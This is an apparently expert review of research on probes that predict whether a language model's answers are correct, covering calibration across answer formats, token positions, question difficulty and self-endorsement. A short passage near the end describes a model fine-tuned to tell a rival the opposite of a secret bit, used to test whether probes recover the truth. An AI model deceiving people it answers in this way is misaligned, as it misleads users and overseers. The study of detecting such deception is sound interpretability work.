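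The failure on GSM8K is one of transfer, because probes trained and tested on the same dataset ranked questions reasonably well on every dataset, including GSM8K. Training on more trivia questions didn't help. About 2,560 were enough to match the full training set of more than 48,000, but performance on GSM8K stayed near chance at every size.

Yang and colleagues provide the missing probabilities for newer models. They estimated each question's expected accuracy from 100 sampled answers and trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt. The table gives capability Brier scores for Qwen3-8B. The last column is calculated from the paper's random baseline, which always scores 1/12 worse than a constant prediction of 0.5.

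| Test data | Probe trained on TriviaQA | Probe trained on MATH | Constant forecast of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.108 | 0.298 | 0.203 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.064 | 0.830 | 0.228 |
| GSM8K | 0.318 | 0.041 | 0.231 |
| MATH-500 | 0.322 | 0.048 | 0.195 |
| MMLU | 0.201 | 0.116 | 0.203 |

Each probe did well on its own kind of question and worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 on the other kind. The score of 0.830 is very high, because a mean squared error that large means the typical forecast was off by about 0.9. Xi and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3-14B answered only 7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so the mathematics probe was probably predicting near-certain success on questions the model almost never answered correctly.

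The TriviaQA probe transferred better to GSM8K for the other two models, with Brier scores of 0.118 for Olmo and 0.078 for gpt-oss-20b. Transfer from mathematics to SimpleQA was poor for all three models.

The MMLU row is the closest to a test across formats, since both training sets are open-ended and MMLU is usually multiple-choice. On MMLU, the probe trained on TriviaQA was barely better than always predicting 0.5 for Qwen3-8B, but clearly better for the other two models, with Brier scores of 0.130 and 0.098. However, the subject matter also changed, and without a probe trained on MMLU for comparison, the results can't show how much moving to MMLU worsened calibration.

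Xi and colleagues read their trivia-trained probe later, after the model had finished reasoning and just before its final answer. On MATH-500, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the answers were correct. The "I know" predictor showed the same pattern on arithmetic. The probe's ranking was better than the near-chance ranking that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on word problems.

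The position of the probe might explain the difference. A long calculation can go wrong at any step, and a probe read after the question can't detect errors made later. But the two studies also used different models, datasets and probes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Before and after an open-ended answer

A fairer test uses the same model and questions at both positions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) does this with five open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters and nine datasets. The models used greedy decoding, so each question had one answer and one grade. Kale fitted one linear probe before the answer and another after it, each reading the last token of a prompt asking the model how likely it was to be right.

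| Subject | AUROC before the answer | AUROC before, with distillation | AUROC after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Reading the probe after the answer helped in every subject, but it helped least in mathematics, where the hypothesis about slips in the working predicts the largest gain. Two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also stated their confidence in words, and those statements fit the hypothesis better. Their AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.61 before the answer to 0.77 after it. The completed working may contain evidence that a linear probe on a single token misses.

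Calibration improved too. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.161 before the answer to 0.104 after it. Kale selected the questions so that neither correct nor incorrect answers made up more than 65% of the data, and these figures may therefore not hold for a model that is right 90% of the time.

The middle column shows a way to get some of the later probe's accuracy without waiting for the answer. Kale first trained a probe on activations after the answer, which gave each training case a probability $t_i$. A second predictor then learned to estimate $t_i$ from the activations before the answer, by minimising

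$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2.$$

The best such estimate is the average of $t_i$ among cases that look the same before the answer. If the later probe is calibrated for those cases, this average equals their share of correct answers, which is the question score. The method therefore has the same target as training on right-or-wrong grades, but uses smoother labels. It lowered ECE on factual questions from 0.161 to 0.133, about halfway to the later probe's 0.104. Any bias in the later probe passes into the labels.

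Kale also reports that distillation beats direct training with as few as 25 examples, but this comparison favours distillation because the later probe had already been trained on the full training set. The distilled predictors kept their advantage in ECE on unseen datasets from the same subject but did much worse when the subject changed.

Sampling several answers is another way to smooth the labels. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) labels each question with the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong, much as Kadavath and colleagues did with 30. These labels are right on average but noisy. For a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time, the standard deviation of the label is 0.15 with ten samples, 0.09 with 30 and 0.05 with the 100 that Yang and colleagues used.

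Their probe read every token of the prompt. It learned a vector $q$ that determined how much weight each token's activation $h_j$ received:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot h_k)}.$$

A logistic formula then turned $\hat{h}$ into a probability. For comparison, Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained the same kind of probe on the answer tokens. The table shows AUROC averaged over five models of up to 9 billion parameters. All three datasets have open-ended questions about a passage in the prompt.

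| Dataset | Before the answer, right-or-wrong labels | Before the answer, soft labels | After the answer, right-or-wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| Natural Questions | 0.708 | 0.729 | 0.726 |
| HotpotQA | 0.622 | 0.650 | 0.705 |

When both probes were trained on the same kind of label, the one read after the answer had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.08 higher than the one read after the question. The gap was largest on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. Soft labels closed all of the gap on Natural Questions, about half of it on SQuAD and a third on HotpotQA. The gap also depended on the model, and for Qwen3.5-9B the two probes ranked answers about equally well on all three datasets. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report no calibration measure, and they chose when to stop training by AUROC, so better ranking doesn't imply better probabilities.

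Xi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to state its confidence in words, training it on either a probe's score or the share of correct answers among the model's samples. The sampled share was the better estimate of the model's accuracy, but training on it produced a less calibrated model than training on the probe's score. They suggest that the sampled share contains variation the activations don't encode, which a model can only memorise.

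In that study, replacing each answer's probe score with the average over 20 answers to the same question made the fine-tuned model slightly better calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, with an ECE of 0.099 instead of 0.113. The change was small because Qwen3-14B's individual scores were already close to the question averages, with a correlation of 0.987 across the training answers. Together with the AUROC of 0.65 that Xi and colleagues measured among answers to the same question, this shows that a probe read after a full chain of reasoning can still produce something close to a question score rather than an answer score.

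### When the question already contains the options

Probes read at the two positions may differ less in their predictions on multiple-choice questions, because the prompt contains every possible answer and the model's reply can be a single letter. At the last token of the prompt, the model multiplies its final activation vector by a fixed matrix to get the probability of each letter. Under greedy decoding, the model answers with the most probable letter, so this vector determines the choice before the model writes anything. In an open-ended question, the vector at that position determines only the first token of the answer.

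*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compared logistic probes read just before the answer with probes read one token later, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The probes were on the last layer of Qwen3.5 models in four sizes, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version.

| Model size | Instruction-tuned, before | Instruction-tuned, after | Base, before | Base, after |
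|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.637 | 0.626 | 0.602 | 0.610 |
| 2 billion | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.771 |
| 4 billion | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.750 | 0.784 |
| 9 billion | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.843 |

For the instruction-tuned models, the extra token raised AUROC by only 0.005 on average, and it fell slightly for two of the four. With 1,000 questions, changes this small could easily be due to chance. The average gain for base models was 0.030, mostly from the 2-billion-parameter model. Yeom and colleagues don't report ECE or Brier scores for these probes, so we can't tell whether the probabilities agreed as closely as the rankings did.

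Miftakhova and Zaytsev also found little difference between the two positions on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. A simpler linear probe, which averaged the activations of all tokens with equal weight, had an AUROC of 0.69 both before and after the answer on Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.64 both times on Qwen2.5-3B. The attention probe scored 0.74 before and 0.75 after on the larger model. On the smaller one, it scored exactly 0.50 at both positions, which suggests that its training failed. Soft labels, which were very useful for open-ended questions, lowered the attention probe's AUROC before the answer on the larger model from 0.74 to 0.57.

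The results for yes/no questions depended on the probe. On BoolQ, the averaging probe was far better after the answer for all four models tested, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 compared with 0.69 to 0.82 before it. The attention probe reached about 0.9 or more before the answer for three of the models and gained 0.01 or less after it. Only Qwen2.5-7B gained much with this probe, from 0.84 to 0.94. In the other three models, the prompt's activations already contained the information needed to predict correctness. The averaging probe probably did worse before the answer because averaging over a long passage diluted that information.

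These results fit the idea that the probe's position matters less when the options are visible, but they don't test it properly. MMLU-Pro differs from SQuAD in subject, difficulty and the presence of a passage, as well as in format. None of these studies compared the two positions on the same questions with and without options. Such a test would also need to report calibration and include sampled answers. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, the activations before the answer contain both probabilities but can't show which letter will be sampled.

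### Refitting a probe and moving it

Kale trained a separate probe for each position, as did Miftakhova and Zaytsev, and Yeom and colleagues appear to have done the same. Training separate probes measures how much information about correctness a probe can extract at each position, but not whether a probe trained at one position would give meaningful probabilities at the other.

A simple shift in the activations would be enough to break the probe's calibration. Suppose a question-token probe computes a sum of 0.4 for a question and correctly outputs $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.6$. If the activations after the answer add 1.5 to every sum, the same probe outputs $\sigma(1.9) \approx 0.87$. AUROC does not change, but every probability is too high. A probe refitted at the new position would learn a different constant and avoid the problem.

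A probe trained at one position can therefore fail at another even when the information it needs is present there. Probes trained separately at each position can both succeed, even if neither would work at the other's position. The same applies to different tokens within an answer, since activations on a letter, a full stop and the end of a paragraph can differ just as much.

The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues built produces an output at every token, so a user could easily make this mistake by reading it after an answer. But they trained it only at the end of the question, and its good calibration on trivia applies to that position.

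The averaging rule allows a partial check of calibration without an answer key. A user can sample several answers to each question, average the answer-token probabilities and compare the result with the question-token probability. If the two differ systematically across many questions, at least one of the probes is miscalibrated. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are calibrated, because two probes trained on the same format may both be wrong by the same amount in a new format.

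## Which token should be read when the answer is a letter, a phrase or a long text?

A probe that reads the answer token gets a different kind of input in each format, even if the model's knowledge stays the same. In Lu's experiments, the answer token was the end of a number in arithmetic problems, the end of an actor's name in film questions, and an option letter in the tests of transfer to new tasks. Lu also removed any final full stop before storing the activations. Without that step, the probe would have read punctuation for some answers and the end of a name for others.

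These tokens differ in how much they reveal about the answer. The vector at the end of a name can represent the whole name, but the letter B means nothing without the list of options. A true/false verdict ends in "true" or "false" whatever the question, and a bare statement usually ends with a full stop.

A probe also produces a probability at tokens where none makes sense. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of probes that confidently label words such as "the", "city" and "of" as true or false near the start of a statement, before the words form a claim. The paper argues that the useful position isn't known in advance and that probes should have a way to find it.

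### Exact answer tokens in free text

Finding the right token is hardest in long replies. Orgad, Toker and colleagues studied this problem in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), using four older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of the text that follows. For example, "Hartford" is the exact answer token in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city".

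For open-ended questions, they first searched each reply for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, with up to five attempts, and checked that the copied text occurred in the reply. They discarded questions for which this failed.

The search needs an answer key, which a user would not have. It also uses different methods to locate correct and incorrect answers, so a probe could benefit from any systematic difference in the text those methods select. The key isn't essential, though, because models can extract the short answers from their own replies. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, the four models did so 95% to 99% of the time.

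Orgad and colleagues trained a separate logistic probe for each position and chose the best layer for each. The table shows AUROC for some of their results. The task in WinoBias is to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to.

| Model and dataset | End of question | End of reply | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, WinoBias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
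| Mistral-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B, film roles | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Probes usually did best when they read the exact answer token, but the gain ranged from almost nothing to 0.18. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe that read the end of the reply did worse than one that read only the question. Whether answer-token probes beat question-token probes can therefore depend on which answer token the researchers choose.

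Probes at the exact answer token could also choose among answers to the same question, which a score based on the question alone cannot do. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest probe score. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model did not consistently prefer the right answer.

The probes generalised poorly between the study's ten datasets. For each test dataset, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on the other datasets, using the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset. Most of these probes ranked answers better than chance, but they rarely beat a baseline that needs no training. That baseline is the lowest raw score (logit) that the model gave to any exact answer token. The probes that beat it were mainly trained and tested on datasets that require similar skills, such as recalling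 facts. A mismatch in token position probably does not explain the failures, because training and testing used the same kind of token.

Even this result overstates the probes' performance, because Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a reversed signal is still informative. A user who relied on the probabilities from a probe with a reversed signal would trust the wrong answers. The study reports no measure of calibration, and its datasets differ in the skills they test as well as in format.

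### Evidence from the question and from the answer alone

Later work suggests why a probe that works on a name might fail on a letter. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined probes on 12 models and four open-ended datasets, using GPT-4o to locate the exact answer tokens. They blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, so that the later tokens could not take in information from those words. This changed the probe's prediction for some answers but not for others.

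Sorting answers by whether the verdict changed guarantees some difference between the two groups, so Luo and colleagues' second test is more informative. They deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's probability shifted substantially for answers in the first group but hardly moved for those in the second, where the probe was relying on the text of the answer itself. Answers in the second group were also less often correct and tended to concern obscure subjects.

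An option letter such as "B" is neither plausible nor implausible on its own. A probe trained on names and dates may therefore lose some of the evidence it uses when it is applied to letters, especially on questions the model knows little about. This is a prediction, since Luo and colleagues did not test multiple-choice questions.

They also found that a single linear formula did not work equally well for both kinds of evidence. Two specialised probes, weighted by a third that estimated which kind of evidence applied, raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.81 for Llama-3-8B. An ordinary pair of probes reached 0.79.

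Probes trained on short answers can work on long ones when the skill stays the same. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes on bare arithmetic queries and applied them to the calculation steps in worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The probes classified steps as right or wrong with up to 85% accuracy, but the study doesn't show whether the probes' probabilities were calibrated.

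### How a model arrives at a letter

On a multiple-choice question, a model must find the right option and produce its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found that these two steps happen at different places in the prompt. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Their prompts listed four lettered options on separate lines and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token would be a letter. They used 2,365 school science questions and a simple task in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it.

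The account has three steps:

1. As the model reads each option, its activations come to reflect whether that option is correct. A logistic probe can detect this at the line break after the option.
2. After the last option, the activations indicate which place in the list holds the winning option.
3. At "Answer: (", the model converts that place into a letter.

| Position in the prompt | What a linear probe can read | Layers where it works |
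|---|---|---|
| Line break after each option | Whether that option is correct | Middle and late |
| Line break after the last option | Which place in the list holds the winner | Mainly middle |
| "Answer: (" | Which letter goes with the winner | Late |

The per-option probes were weak in early layers and improved through the middle layers. Wong and colleagues trained them on science questions and then applied them unchanged to the colour task. AUROC was 1.0 in layers 12 to 27 of Llama and layers 20 to 35 of Qwen, and the highest-scoring option was always correct. However, the colour task is very easy, and both tasks used the same prompt layout.

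Wong and colleagues separated the winning option from its letter by shuffling the letters while keeping the option texts in order. They then applied the probes trained on the original prompts. At the line break after the last option, the probes still identified the winning option's place in the list but not its new letter. Near the opening bracket, they identified the new letter in late layers but no longer identified the place.

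The researchers also tested whether the model uses these signals. They ran each question twice, swapping two options or their letters the second time, and copied selected parts of the activations from the first run into the second. Copying the signal for the overall winner had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but at the opening bracket it fully restored the model's preference for the original letter. Copying the per-option signal between options with the same letter restored 75% to 87% of that preference in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. The signals at the line breaks therefore influence the choice, but the model selects a letter only at the end of the prompt.

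The last token of the prompt is therefore a poor basis for comparing formats, because it can already hold the model's full answer only when the options are listed. The evidence comes from two small models, one prompt layout and replies without written reasoning, so the exact layers may differ in other models.

Wong and colleagues also describe the per-option label both as the correct option and as the option the model selects. This ambiguity matters for calibration. The two are nearly always the same on easy questions, but they can differ on harder ones, so a probe for the correct option is not a probe for the option the model selects.

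### The right option and the chosen option

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a knowledge probe to estimate which option is correct and a prediction probe to estimate which one the model will choose. Both read the last token of the answer prefix, just before the model answers, and output one probability per option. Prediction probes were often more than 90% accurate. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

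| Questions | Model's accuracy | Knowledge probe's accuracy | Probe and model pick the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | 76.3% | 62.1% |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 59.9% | 89.1% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with four options | 32.6% | 36.6% | 53.7% |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 54.7% | 54.9% | 91.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.0% | 85.2% | 98.0% |

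Park and colleagues interpret the large gaps as knowledge that the model has but does not use. Part of the gap may instead come from what the probe learned about the dataset. On about half of the BBQ questions, the right option is that the answer can't be determined. Llama chose this option 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the probes. A probe could therefore do much better than Llama just by learning to favour it.

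Neither probe gives the probability that the chosen answer is correct. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia, and the probes give these invented probabilities:

| Option | Knowledge probe | Prediction probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Perth | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The model chooses Sydney, so the best available estimate of the chance that its answer is correct is the knowledge probe's 0.30 for Sydney. The knowledge probe's highest value, 0.50, is for an option the model did not choose. The prediction probe's 0.70 is the chance that the model would choose Sydney, and it could be just as high if the model always got this question wrong.

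Before the model has chosen, one can average over its possible choices. If $K_i$ is the knowledge probe's probability for option $i$ and $P_i$ is the prediction probe's, the estimate is

$$\sum_i P_i K_i = 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.32.$$

This assumes that, given the two sets of probabilities, the model's choice provides no further evidence about which option is right, which will often be false. For example, if a knowledge probe gives 0.30 to each of 100 options and 30 of them are correct, the probe is calibrated over all 100. If the model chooses 40 of these options and is right on 20, then 50% of the chosen options are correct, compared with only 17% of the rejected ones. Using 0.30 as the probability for a chosen option would therefore make the probe underconfident by 0.20.

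A better combination would learn from labelled cases how much weight to give each probe. If $c$ is the chosen option and $\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of a probability, one could fit

$$p = \sigma\bigl(a\,\ell(K_c) + b\,\ell(P_c) + d\bigr)$$

to whether the chosen option was correct. Unlike the separate outputs for each option, the result would have the same meaning as an open-ended correctness probability. Park and colleagues did not try this, because they used the probes to change the model's answers rather than to estimate their reliability.

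Their method shifts the activations so that the prediction probe's outputs match the knowledge probe's. It raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. At most a small part of this effect carried over to open-ended answers. When the researchers applied the directions learned from multiple-choice questions to open-ended answers from Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA but fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

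### Long answers with no single answer phrase

A computer program has no single answer phrase like "Hartford", because an error on any line can make the whole program wrong. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared four fixed token positions in programs. Four open-weight models each wrote ten responses to 1,055 algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test. The probes were small ensembles of decision trees that read the final layer.

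Klassert reports AUROC and the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's Brier score to the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the overall accuracy. A skill score of 0 means the probe does no better than the constant forecast, and 1 means its forecasts are perfect. Each cell lists AUROC, then the skill score.

| Token read | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron 3 Nano | Olmo 3.1 32B |
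|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in the response | 0.86 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.82 / 0.28 |
| First in the code | 0.88 / 0.43 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.83 / 0.29 | 0.84 / 0.35 |
| Last in the code | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.34 | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.85 / 0.33 |
| Last in the response | 0.90 / 0.48 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.86 / 0.38 | 0.85 / 0.35 |

Reading the last code token gave the highest AUROC for all four models, sometimes by a tiny margin, but the best skill score only for Nemotron. For GPT-OSS-20B, probes at the first and last code tokens ranked programs almost equally well, but the skill score was 0.40 at the first and 0.34 at the last, probably because calibration was poorer at the last token. The position with the highest AUROC can therefore give worse probabilities.

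Reading more tokens didn't reliably help. Combining the first and last tokens gave no consistent gain, and a network that processed the whole program in sequence did worse than reading only the best single token for every model on LiveCodeBench.

Klassert also trained and tested probes on tokens drawn at random from the end of each response. With tokens from only the last 0.1% of the response, AUROC was 0.90 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.86 for GPT-OSS-20B. It fell to 0.82 and 0.72 when the tokens could come from anywhere after the start of the code. A probe can therefore learn to work at many positions, but it ranks programs less accurately than one trained for a single late position.

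The probabilities in this study apply only to responses that contain a program. Klassert removed the rest, which made up about half of Nemotron's responses. These often lacked a program because the model had reached its length limit. A correct program appeared in 87.5% of Nemotron's remaining responses, but in only 44% of all its responses. A probe calibrated on the filtered set would therefore be far too confident for a user who counts a missing program as a failure. The same problem can arise whenever researchers discard free-text replies without a recognisable answer. It is less likely with multiple-choice questions, because replies rarely lack a letter.

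### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A test of whether a probe stays calibrated across formats should use the same layer for each format. Orgad and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each token position, but someone who applies a probe to a new format can't change its layer without refitting it. The layer matters especially for multiple-choice questions, because the activations at the end of the prompt change from middle to late layers.

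The token also needs to play the same role in both formats. One option is to restate each answer in a fixed sentence before reading the activations. If a model picks B, the researcher would add "The answer is Canberra" and read the last token of the name, then do the same with an open-ended answer. Another option is to follow every answer with the same question about whether it is correct, as Kapoor and colleagues did in their best method. The final token is then identical in both formats, but the probe may pick up the model's judgement of its own answer instead of correctness.

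The prompts should differ only in the list of options, because other changes in wording can affect AUROC. Klassert compared two versions of the prompts for BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that rely on software libraries. Adding worked examples and changing the layout raised the best single-token AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.65 to 0.72 but lowered it for Qwen3-Coder from 0.68 to 0.64. The tasks were the same and Klassert retrained the probes for each version, but the models also wrote different programs.

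Shuffling the letters, as Wong and colleagues did, would be another check. If the model still chooses the same option text under a new letter, a correctness probe should give that answer about the same probability. A large change would mean the probe depends partly on the letter, which an open-ended answer doesn't have.

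## Does a probe that crosses formats read correctness or something that accompanies it?

A correctness probe can rank answers well in a new format without detecting correctness itself. It might instead detect the format of the prompt, the apparent difficulty of the question, or the model's endorsement of its own answer (whether it would call the answer correct if asked). All three usually correlate with correctness, but the probe's results when the format changes depend on which one it detects.

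| What the probe reads | Ranking in the new format | Probabilities in the new format |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Above chance, even between answers to the same question and where the model misjudges its answer | Reliable if the signal is near perfect, otherwise off when accuracy changes |
| Format | At chance among answers in any one format | The same for every answer in a format |
| Difficulty | Above chance if the same questions stay hard, but at chance between answers to one question | Off by the change in accuracy |
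| Endorsement | Above chance if the model judges its answers well, but below chance where it misjudges them | Too high if the model endorses a larger share of wrong answers, or makes more errors to endorse |

A probe can learn to read the format only if its training data contain more than one format. Mistral-Small-24B answered 80% of MMLU questions correctly with answer options and 45% without them. A probe trained on equal numbers of both could give every multiple-choice answer a score of 0.80 and every open-ended answer 0.45. On that mixture it would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.69, even though its scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either format.

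Poor calibration after a change of format is compatible with every row of the table, so it can't show what a probe reads. Testing how the probe ranks carefully chosen answers is more useful.

### Difficulty

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pairs of answers that AUROC compares by whether both belong to the same question. If a fraction $\lambda$ of them do, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

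Like the question scores discussed earlier, a score that depends only on difficulty has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5. In a study with one answer per question, $\lambda$ is 0, and difficulty alone could produce even a very high AUROC. Kapoor and colleagues' transfer test had this design.

Question difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut scored each answer by how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeeded, without using the answer's text or the activations. This score had an AUROC of 0.87 on about 192,000 mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and 0.92 on answers by Llama-3.3-70B to 64 hard science questions with four options.

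Bulut also rebuilt a published kind of probe that reads a model's activations four tokens into its reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.85 when pooled across problems but 0.50 among answers to the same problem. A model has written almost nothing by its fourth token, so this result is weak evidence about probes that read a finished answer. Xi and colleagues' probes, which read activations after the reasoning, had a within-question AUROC of about 0.65.

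*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives some evidence that an answer-specific signal also appears earlier. It studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, using only replies that had not yet stated an answer. When it compared a correct and an incorrect reply to the same question, it scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. That figure comes from 73 pairs, so the true value could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and the same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and on a second version of the model.

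Another way to test the difficulty account is to predict one model's correctness from a different model's activations. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues did this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), using activations at the last token of each question from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Another model's activations usually predicted correctness about as well as the model's own. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that sentence embeddings matched their frozen probe.

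But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe for one model's success would mostly predict the other's. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions where the two models differed, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. Question-token probes therefore seem to detect mainly how difficult a question is for models in general, plus a smaller signal about what a particular model can recall. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over prompt features and a coarse difficulty category.

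### When the model misjudges its own answer

Models often judge their own answers correctly, so a probe trained on correctness labels might learn to read the model's judgement instead of correctness. If the judgement and the labels always agreed in the training data, more data of the same kind could not show which one the probe had learned.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example of this problem. A version of Gemma-2-9B learned to tell an ally the value of a secret bit and to tell a rival the opposite. On ally trials, the true value and the answer the model should give are identical. A probe trained on only those trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, so it ranked almost every pair of trials with different bit values backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also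 had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels, but it does show that the true value could still be decoded from the activations.

In a study published in July 2026, Lu looked for the same problem in correctness probes for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B. The questions were mathematics problems and requests to name the actor who played a film character. Each model answered each question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, drew one answer of each kind, and asked the model in a separate turn, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?"

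A pair stayed in the data only if the model was confident about both answers, with a probability of "yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Between 362 and 2,775 distinct questions remained for each model and subject. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the request to judge it. The answers fall into four groups:

| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
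| Correct answer | A | B |
| Incorrect answer | C | D |

Correctness and endorsement disagree in groups B and C, so a probe that reads correctness should score B above C, and one that reads endorsement should do the reverse.

Lu first computed a plain correctness direction, the average activation of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, without using the model's judgements. Since each question supplied one answer of each kind, differences in difficulty cancel out of this direction. Lu then used the group averages $\mu_A$ to $\mu_D$ to separate the effect of endorsement from that of correctness:

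$$W_{\text{endorse}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\bigr], \qquad W_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\bigr].$$

The first compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the second compares correct with incorrect answers while holding endorsement fixed. The table shows how well each direction transferred to groups B and C in the other subject, averaged over the middle and later layers.

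| Model | Transfer | Plain correctness direction, AUROC for correctness | $W_{\text{correct}}$, AUROC for correctness | $W_{\text{endorse}}$, AUROC for endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics to films | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films to mathematics | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics to films | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films to mathematics | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
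| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics to films | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films to mathematics | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics to films | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films to mathematics | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

The plain correctness direction was below chance in all eight transfers, ranking wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected in 57% to 87% of pairs. Changing the subject does not fully explain this. When Lu fitted and tested $W_{\text{correct}}$ on different questions from the same subject, it was above chance only for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.69. The other seven values were between 0.22 and 0.48.

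### From free text to option letters

Lu then applied the same directions, without refitting, to 400 four-option MMLU questions and 790 two-option TruthfulQA questions. Lu presented each option letter in turn as the assistant's reply, and the model judged whether it was correct. Two training subjects, two test sets and four models gave 16 transfers. On the answers the model misjudged, the AUROC of $W_{\text{endorse}}$ for endorsement was above 0.5 in all 16, ranging from 0.54 to 0.82. The AUROC of $W_{\text{correct}}$ for correctness was below 0.5 in all 16, ranging from 0.21 to 0.49, although the difference from chance was statistically clear in only 11.

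This is the closest thing in the study to a test across formats, but the subject also changed, and the answer letters were supplied rather than chosen by the model.

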